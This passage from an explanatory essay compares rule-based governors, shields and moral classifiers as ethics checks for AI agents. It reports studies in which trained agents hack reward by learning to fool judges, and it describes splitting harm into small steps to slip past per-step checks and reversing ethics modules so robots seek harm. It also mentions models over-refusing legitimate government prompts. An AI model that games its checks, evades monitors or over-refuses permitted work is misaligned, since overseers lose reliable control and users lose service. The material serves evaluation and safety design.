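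A hand-coded check applies its rule literally, even in an unfamiliar situation that the rule fits badly. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) studied programs that compare an agent's answer to a maths problem with the known solution. More than 99% of the answers that the rule-based programs accepted were right. But the programs also rejected 14% of correct answers, often because the agent had written them in an unexpected form, such as 180 minutes instead of 3 hours. They rejected 22% of correct answers on the hardest set of problems and more than 40% on general science questions.

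The rejections increased with stronger agents, which solve harder problems whose answers are more difficult to match. A strict check is therefore likely to block more good actions when a builder switches to a more capable agent, even if the rules stay the same.

A shield's guarantee lapses when a reading contradicts the shield's model. An alarm can signal this, but it does not cover facts the model leaves out, such as the temperature of the water in a tank. A classifier has no such alarm unless someone builds one.

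### Harm over several steps

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an assistant that sends email and transfers money, with a rule limiting the total it may send to any recipient in a day. If the limit is €1,000 and the assistant proposes ten transfers of €200 to one recipient in a day, a written rule that keeps a running total will block the sixth, but a classifier that reads one transfer at a time will judge each to be an ordinary payment.

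Ray proves that a written check can enforce a policy if and only if every violation happens at a definite step and the check can keep the necessary records. The daily limit meets both conditions. A ban on emailing personal information to strangers also needs a judge to recognise personal information.

Many existing checks do not keep such records. *AgentTrust* (2026), the paper on the earlier version of Yang's system, notes that the rules in NeMo Guardrails, a widely used toolkit, do not reason about sequences of steps. When the norm involves a total or a time limit, adding a counter to a hand-coded check is easy. A classifier has to be given the history with each action and trained on whole labelled sequences, and it still has to do the addition.

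### Situations with no acceptable option

A list of prohibitions can rule out every action available to an agent. The agent then stops, which may be harmful but is easy to notice. Winfield's rescue robot also failed visibly when it hesitated between two people in equal danger.

If a classifier deducts the same amount from every option, their order doesn't change, and the agent still picks the option it already ranked highest. Mujtaba and colleagues built a viewer to find scenes where this happens. It displays an agent's path through a game and marks the violations. To fix either kind of check, somebody has to decide which wrong is worse. With written rules, that person adds a priority, but a classifier needs people to compare pairs of bad options, because examples labelled only "wrong" or "not clearly wrong" don't rank the wrong ones.

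### Agents that learn around the check

An agent trained under written rules can learn norm avoidance, as Alcaraz's taxi did when it waited until evening, when the speed limit no longer applied. An agent trained under a learned judge can instead find cases that the judge gets wrong. It can do this without intending to deceive, just by choosing whatever scores highest.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example. A model produces three possible answers:

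| Answer | How often the model produces it | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The judge ranks A above B, which is right, and its mistake about C seldom matters because C is rare. Now let the model draw several answers and submit the one with the highest score:

| Answers drawn | Average score from the judge | Average true quality |
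|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With ten draws, the judge mostly picks A and quality improves. With a hundred, C appears 87% of the time, and the judge picks it whenever it appears. The score keeps rising, so someone who watched only the score would think the hundred draws had helped.

Huang and colleagues observed this in real training. They fine-tuned a small language model to recognise correct answers that the rules had rejected. In ordinary tests, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. They then used the model and the rules together to reward an agent. After about 450 rounds of training, the agent's reward rose sharply while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to submit a single bracket or a long string of gibberish, which the fine-tuned model accepted as correct.

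The same model without fine-tuning did better. Combined with the rules, it raised the agent's average test score from 55.0 to 57.3, and the agent did not learn to fool it. But it could still be fooled. When the researchers gave it a meaningless symbol as an answer, it accepted the symbol as correct 24% of the time. They suspect that the agent was too weak to discover this trick. A judge that one agent does not learn to fool during training may therefore fail with a stronger agent.

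Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of an agent's apparent improvement during training was real. At regular intervals, they took the checklist items the judge had just started awarding points for and had three stronger models check the answers. With a weak judge on medical questions, all three models rejected 39% of the new points early in training and 65% at the end. On science questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

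An ordinary accuracy test would not have predicted this, because before training the weak judge had wrongly awarded points on only about 10% of the medical items. A separate medical benchmark confirmed that the agent got worse. The agent's score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain.

The decline can also start almost immediately. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions earned steadily higher rewards over the first 45 of 476 training steps, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, its accuracy on a larger test had dropped by 43 percentage points, and its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

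But an imperfect judge does not always make an agent worse. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a judge that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly. The damage depends on whether the judge's errors favour something the agent can learn to do.

None of these studies tested a moral classifier, so they are only indirect evidence about conscience modules. The agents that Hendrycks and colleagues steered did not obviously learn to get around the classifier, but they may have been too weak to do so. The risk is greatest when the classifier's verdicts are used in training. It is lower when the module is added after training, but an agent that chooses among many proposed actions can still end up with ones that the classifier wrongly passes.

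Retraining the judge on the tricks an agent has found slows the decline, but each round helps less, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Choosing a different kind of judge may take less effort. Huang and colleagues found that judges that output a verdict directly were much harder to fool than judges that first write out their reasoning. One of the direct judges stayed very close to the true reward throughout training. This is encouraging for conscience modules, because the classifiers of Hendrycks and colleagues also output a score directly.

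### Rare violations and false alarms

A written rule that is too broad blocks the same harmless action every time, so the people affected can describe the problem and an engineer can narrow the rule. A classifier's false alarms are more scattered, and they can outnumber its correct alarms many times over when violations are rare.

For some wrongs, including trespassing, the test games of Mujtaba and colleagues contain about 100 choices that involve the wrong and nearly 20,000 that do not. Their trespassing classifier caught 96.6% of the violations and was right about 93.5% of all choices. In round numbers:

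| | Trespassing | Not trespassing |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 97 | 1,300 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 18,700 |

Only 97 of about 1,400 alarms are correct, or 7%. A program that never raised an alarm would classify about 99.5% of the choices correctly, so it would be more accurate than the classifier even though it would catch nothing.

The published results do not list the number of false alarms, but they include recall, which is the share of violations caught, and F1, a score that combines recall with precision. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and it follows from the other two:

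precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1)

For trespassing this gives 0.134 × 0.966 / (1.932 − 0.134) = 7.2%, which agrees with the count above. The other classifiers vary widely:

| Wrong | Share of violations caught | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 96% | 45% |
| Deception | 85% | 29% |
| Killing | 94% | 11% |
| Trespassing | 97% | 7% |
| Stealing | 98% | 6% |
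| Unfairness | 67% | 1% |

If the test had as many violations as innocent choices, as the training data did, 94% of the trespassing alarms would be right. The classifier's error rates are the same in both cases, and only the number of innocent choices differs.

Mujtaba and colleagues accept the false alarms because they consider a missed violation worse, which is reasonable in a game. But a module that blocked every flagged choice would block about one in 15 innocent choices. If the errors were independent, it would have a 74% chance of wrongly blocking at least one of 20 innocent choices. A person reviewing the alarms would read 13 false ones for each real one, and would probably soon start approving them without much thought.

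A second check can reduce false alarms. If an independent judge confirmed 95% of the real violations and 5% of the false alarms, 92 correct alarms and 65 false ones would remain, so 59% would be correct. The benefit shrinks if both judges make the same mistakes. Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms, but more violations are missed. Ray shows that the available information sets a best possible trade-off between false alarms and misses, which no combination of judges using that information can beat. To do better, a builder has to give the judge more information, such as the scene as well as the action.

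Written rules have the same problem when they rely on a camera to detect rare events, as with the robot that looked for a few combatants in a village of civilians.

### The causes side by side

| Cause | How a written rule fails | How a classifier fails | Is it visible at the time? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing norm | Allows the act, unless the default is to refuse | Guesses from similar cases, or overlooks a kind of wrong that nobody labelled | Only if the default is to refuse | Rule: add a line. Classifier: label examples and retrain |
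| Wrong facts | Applies the norm to the wrong case | Judges a wrong description | Seldom, though a rule's log shows the wrong fact later | Rule: improve the sensing. Classifier: improve the descriptions, perhaps retrain |
| Unfamiliar situation | Applies its wording too literally | Returns a normal-looking score | Sometimes with a shield, seldom with a classifier | Rule: extend the definitions or model. Classifier: collect data from the new setting |
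| Harm over several steps | Misses it unless it keeps records or looks ahead | Approves each step separately | Seldom | Rule: add a counter or a model. Classifier: supply the history and label sequences |
| No acceptable option | Leaves the agent with nothing to do | May leave the agent's favourite in first place | Rule: yes. Classifier: only if it logs such cases | Decide which wrong is worse, then write a priority or label comparisons |
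| Agent learns around the check | Agent brings about an exception | Agent finds the judge's errors | Seldom, because the measured results look good | Rule: rewrite the exception. Classifier: retrain repeatedly, with shrinking gains |
| Too much blocking | Blocks the same harmless act every time | Blocks scattered harmless acts | Yes, but the classifier's pattern is harder to recognise | Rule: narrow it. Classifier: raise the threshold or supply more information |

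### An illustration: the neighbour's window

This case is hypothetical and untested. A household robot looks through a neighbour's window and detects a person who has collapsed on the kitchen floor. The door is locked and an ambulance is 12 minutes away. The robot's planner proposes to break the window and climb in.

A governor like Arkin's, adapted to household tasks, might prohibit damaging other people's property and require helping anyone who has collapsed. If the robot can help only by damaging such property, the prohibition always overrides the obligation, so the governor blocks the action and reports which rule it applied. An operator who reads the report can see the mistake immediately. Someone could fix it by adding "unless a person is in danger" to the prohibition, but the robot would then need to distinguish a person who has collapsed from one who is lying under the sink to repair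 a pipe.

A consequence engine simulates both breaking the window and waiting. Suppose it scores the danger to the person as 3 if the robot goes in and 9 if it waits. Winfield's rule picks the lower score, so the robot breaks the window. The engine doesn't score damage to property, so the robot would also break the window to lower someone's danger from 2 to 1. In other cases the robot might do nothing. The engine in Winfield's first robots predicted only movement, such as a person heading for a hole. If the person is lying still, that engine would predict that they are equally safe whatever the robot does, and the robot would stay outside, where it is safest itself.

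A shield with the specification "never damage other people's property" stops the robot from breaking the window, since that would violate the specification at once. Suppose the builder had also required the robot to reach any collapsed person within five minutes. If the abstraction includes people who collapse behind locked doors, no strategy can satisfy both requirements. Because the method Alshiekh and colleagues use plans ahead, the program that computes the shield will report this conflict before anyone switches the robot on. If the abstraction leaves out such emergencies, the program finds no conflict and gives no warning.

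The classifier receives only the text "I break the window". Most people would call that wrong without further explanation, so a score of 0.8 is plausible, and the module deducts 10 from the action's value. A burglar breaking the window would get the same score. "I wait outside" sounds harmless and passes. Even a perfect classifier trained on the labels of Hendrycks and colleagues might block breaking the window, because those labels do not account for what might outweigh a wrong.

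A fuller description, such as "I break the window to reach a neighbour who has collapsed", would probably get a low score. Delphi handled the similar case of killing a bear to save a child. But the outcome then depends on who writes the description. If the agent writes it, training could teach it to mention a collapsed neighbour whenever it proposes to break a window.

### Tests a buyer should ask for

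A single accuracy figure would reveal few of these failures. A buyer can ask the supplier for the following:

1. Counts of misses and false alarms for each norm, from a sample in which violations are as rare as they will be in use.
2. A run in which an oracle replaces the judge, as in the Jiminy Cricket study, to separate the judge's errors from faults in the steering.
3. Results from an agent that is working with the check switched on. Ray shows that scores on recorded actions may not predict these results, because a blocked agent goes on to propose different actions.
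4. A search for wrong actions that the check accepts, before any agent trains against it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends generating many test cases and comparing the check with a stricter one. If the search finds nothing, that covers only the cases it generated.
5. A long training run against the check, with a separate judge that the agent never trains on. The buyer should see both scores over time, and be suspicious if only one of them rises.
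6. The same run with a more capable agent than the one the supplier plans to use.
7. Situations in which every option breaks a norm, and inputs that make no sense. The module should report both instead of returning an ordinary verdict.
8. Harm divided into small steps, such as ten transfers that together exceed a limit.
9. A test in which good behaviour becomes steadily more expensive. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, placed two agents in a simulated orchard, where a tall one could pick fruit for a short one. They then widened a desert between the fruit patches, so that helping took more time. Agents whose training reward included the other's welfare were less put off by the cost. A buyer can similarly raise the reward for a forbidden act. A small deduction will give way at some point, and the supplier should be able to say where.
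10. A timed repair. The buyer picks a wrong verdict, the supplier corrects it, and both then repeat the earlier tests to find out what else has changed.

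## Who can change the norms and who answers for them

Anyone who gains access to a separate checking module can tamper with it as quickly as its supplier can repair it. They can edit a norm, for example by raising a moral classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. They can switch the module off, leaving an agent that may never have learned to behave well without it. They can also reverse it, so that the agent seeks out what the designers wanted to prevent.

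### The helpful robot and the aggressive robot

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed that a reversal takes little work. They imagined a person playing a shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under a cup and the player bets on which one. The player has a robot assistant that can see through the cups. In the laboratory, two buttons on the floor replaced the cups, and two small humanoid robots acted as the player and the assistant. Only the assistant had information about which button was correct.

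About once a second, the assistant's consequence engine worked out which button the player was approaching. It then simulated five options: doing nothing, walking to either button, and pointing at either button. Vanderelst and Winfield changed one line of the program and left the rest, including the prediction code, as it was. That line determined whose result counted and whether the robot tried to improve it or make it worse.

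| Version | Player heads for the correct button | Player heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Does nothing, and the player wins | Points to the correct button, and the player switches and wins |
| Competitive | Goes to the correct button itself and blocks the player | Goes to the correct button and lets the player lose |
| Aggressive | Points to the wrong button, and the player switches and loses | Does nothing, and the player loses |

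The aggressive robot gained nothing from this, because it never went to the correct button itself. Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", since a robot needs the same predictions to help someone as to harm them. The experiment shows how small the change to the program can be. Because the researchers programmed the player to follow the assistant's pointing every time, it doesn't show how well such a robot would deceive a real person.

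Vanderelst and Winfield drew a milder conclusion from the same experiment in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), an earlier version of the paper. They still advocated ethical robots, but argued that preventing misuse would take legislation as well as engineering. By 2018 they seriously doubted that anyone should build ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars, even with strong governance. They worried most about someone hacking a whole fleet. They thought explicit ethics made a robot easier to turn into a weapon, because an attacker has to change only a few rules.

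This argument applies most strongly to modules that can choose actions, as the consequence engine does. A module that can only block actions cannot make a hospital robot point a visitor to the wrong door, but it could still do harm by blocking every route except the one through the isolation ward. A builder can limit this harm by letting the robot stop whenever it has no good option, but a module that can only block actions still cannot start a rescue.

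### Moral classifiers in reverse

Mujtaba and colleagues ran a similar test with trained classifiers. They took agents that had already trained with an artificial conscience and steered them towards violations instead of away from them by changing only the preference, not the classifiers.

The more weight the classifiers had, the more violations the agents committed. Deception, killing and intended harm rose almost to the levels of agents that had never had a conscience. Stealing, trespassing and unfairness rose much less, perhaps because the games offer fewer opportunities for them. Mujtaba and colleagues present this as useful, because an operator may need to undo training that instilled a norm that is wrong or does not suit a new setting.

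Building good behaviour into the agent is therefore not enough to protect it from a reversed module, which acts on the agent's choices from outside. Removing the steering restores the agent's earlier behaviour, because the agent itself doesn't change. A more accurate classifier offers no protection either, because one that recognises killings more reliably can also steer an agent towards them more reliably.

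### Two keys, a stop button and a signature

Arkin and colleagues protect the governor's stored laws of war with a two-key permission. They require the same permission when an operator wants the robot to fire after the governor has blocked the strike. Two authorised people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, must each send a coded authorisation. The operator must also read an explanation of every prohibition the strike would violate and tick each one off. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities.

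One person can stop the robot without giving an explanation. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to leave out the override that lets people authorize firing when the system has forbidden it, so that the system can err only by not firing.

Their published logic is flawed, however, because it treats an override as an instruction to reverse whatever the governor decides. Suppose the governor permits a strike and the operator overrides it to hold fire. If the governor then detects a hospital and withdraws permission while the override is still in force, the override turns that refusal into permission to fire. The two-key rule should prevent this, but a separate stop command that always takes precedence would be safer.

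Before a mission, the operator has to go through a program called the responsibility advisor. It checks the operator's authority and date of training, then displays each obligation to use force in plain language, along with news reports of similar cases. The operator must accept the obligations one by one, review any prohibitions that have changed since training, and type their name to take responsibility.

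Arkin and colleagues tested the advisor on two missions, with an experimenter playing an inexperienced user, and confirmed that it displayed the right rules. They had not yet tested whether it made operators more likely to follow the law. Many people accept long agreements without reading them, so the typed name may not show that the operator understood the rules.

### Protecting a trained classifier

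Some of these protections work just as well for a trained classifier. Whatever produced the verdict, a builder can record overrides, require two people to approve them, and provide a stop button. The same is true of the measures Vanderelst and Winfield discuss: giving users no ethics settings, encrypting the norms, and having the robot check them against a secure server.

The builder also has to decide what happens if the server check fails. In the 2016 paper a failure disables the robot, while in the 2018 version it disables only the ethics module and the robot keeps operating. Operating without the module might be acceptable for a car that still has ordinary collision avoidance, but not for an armed robot whose governor is the main restraint on its weapon.

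Requiring two people to approve a new norm is less useful with a classifier, because they can't read what they are approving. If someone proposes adding "unless a person is in danger" to a written rule, both can judge the wording. Retraining a classifier can change millions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them which verdicts will change. The approvers can compare the old and new verdicts on a fixed set of cases, but they won't see how verdicts changed in other cases.

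They would also have to protect the training examples, because someone could change the norm by relabeling them before retraining starts. The threshold and the steering direction are simple settings that anyone can read, so two-key permission works for them as it does for a written rule.

None of this stops a dishonest manufacturer, because the manufacturer holds the keys. Vanderelst and Winfield compare this risk to the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015 and see no technical remedy, only the threat to the company's reputation and pressure from ethical standards. An inspector can at least read written rules, whereas a bias that a manufacturer introduces through a few thousand training examples would be much harder to find.

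The responsibility advisor is the hardest to adapt to a trained classifier, because a classifier has no list of norms for an operator to accept. The advisor could display the classifier's error rates instead, but an operator who accepts those still can't tell which violations the classifier will miss. Arkin and colleagues avoided this problem by advising against using such models in any of the governor's ethical components.

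### Giving several parties a say

Alcaraz builds on the Jiminy architecture, an earlier design by Liao and colleagues that is unrelated to the text-game study with a similar name. The architecture takes in the preferences and arguments of several stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and law enforcement, and determines which actions an agent may take. It also settles cases in which every action breaks a norm.

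A hospital could use such a design to divide authority over its robot. The nurse, hospital, manufacturer and regulator would each supply arguments, and the builder could let each party edit only its own. A manufacturer that wanted to loosen the rule about the isolation ward would then have to add an argument, which the regulator's arguments might defeat. Two-key permission would matter most for the ranking that decides whose argument prevails, because that would be the most powerful setting.

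A builder could imitate this by training one classifier on each party's judgements and recording which ones flagged an action. But classifiers can't answer each other's arguments. If the nurse's classifier gives an action 0.2 and the regulator's gives it 0.8, the average of 0.5 hides the disagreement and doesn't show who has the better reason. The builder would still need a rule for whose verdict counts.

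### The responsibility gap

Suppose the hospital robot takes a dirty trolley into the isolation ward and a patient falls ill. Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* that nobody may deserve the blame if the robot learns. According to Arkin and colleagues' summary, he reasoned that operators can no longer predict what a learning machine will do, and that it would be unjust to hold people responsible for actions they did not have enough control over.

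Sparrow makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons. The laws of war require someone to be responsible for a war crime. An army could assign that responsibility to the commanding officer, but Sparrow thinks this would be unjust to both the officer and the victims. He concludes that using fully autonomous weapons is unethical.

Arkin and colleagues reply that explicit rules and records make it possible to assign responsibility, though they admit it would be naive to expect this to resolve every case. After an unlawful strike, investigators could identify who wrote the rule of engagement, who translated it into code, who accepted it before the mission and who overrode the governor. Matthias's argument is compatible with this reply, because he accepts that people can check and correct facts and rules that a machine stores in symbolic form.

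The reply works well when the rule was wrong, but less well when the system had the facts wrong. If the ward rule was correct but an image model labelled the door as a cupboard with 96% certainty, the records lead back to a trained model that nobody fully understands. The person who set the certainty threshold accepted that some errors would occur, but could not have foreseen this one. A signature doesn't fully answer Sparrow either, because an officer who signs for the robot accepts the blame without gaining any more control over what it does.

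A moral classifier's log might contain the sentence "I enter the ward with a trolley", a score of 0.37, a threshold of 0.5 and the version of the model. From this, an investigator can find out who set the threshold and whether the description left out that the trolley was dirty. But the log does not show that anyone decided this action was acceptable. The people who labelled the training examples judged other sentences, probably without knowing that a hospital would rely on their answers.

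The supplier and the hospital can answer for the error rate. Suppose the supplier promised that the classifier would miss at most 4% of forbidden entries. If it misses 10%, the supplier is at fault. If it misses 4%, the hospital accepted that risk when it bought the module and has to justify doing so. This makes it possible to assign liability for the patient's illness, much as with the known side effects of a medicine, but it doesn't give the patient a reason for the robot's decision.

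### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Two-key permission and signatures work only if people agree on who has the authority to set the norms. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court after disagreeing about who had that authority. Anthropic, an AI company, had supplied the Pentagon with its Claude models under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

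The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon asked Anthropic in late 2025 to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the department had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence contracts.

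The two limits existed only in the contract, and no checking module enforced them. The government version of Claude had a safeguard that recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. In 2025, other restrictions led the commercial version to refuse some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this.

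In August 2026, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

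On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree.

Neither ruling gives a supplier the right to decide how an army uses its models, and the California court stressed that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes. Matthias wanted an independent third party to design the norms for armed robots. A supplier is not independent, since it can lose its contracts by insisting on a limit. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.
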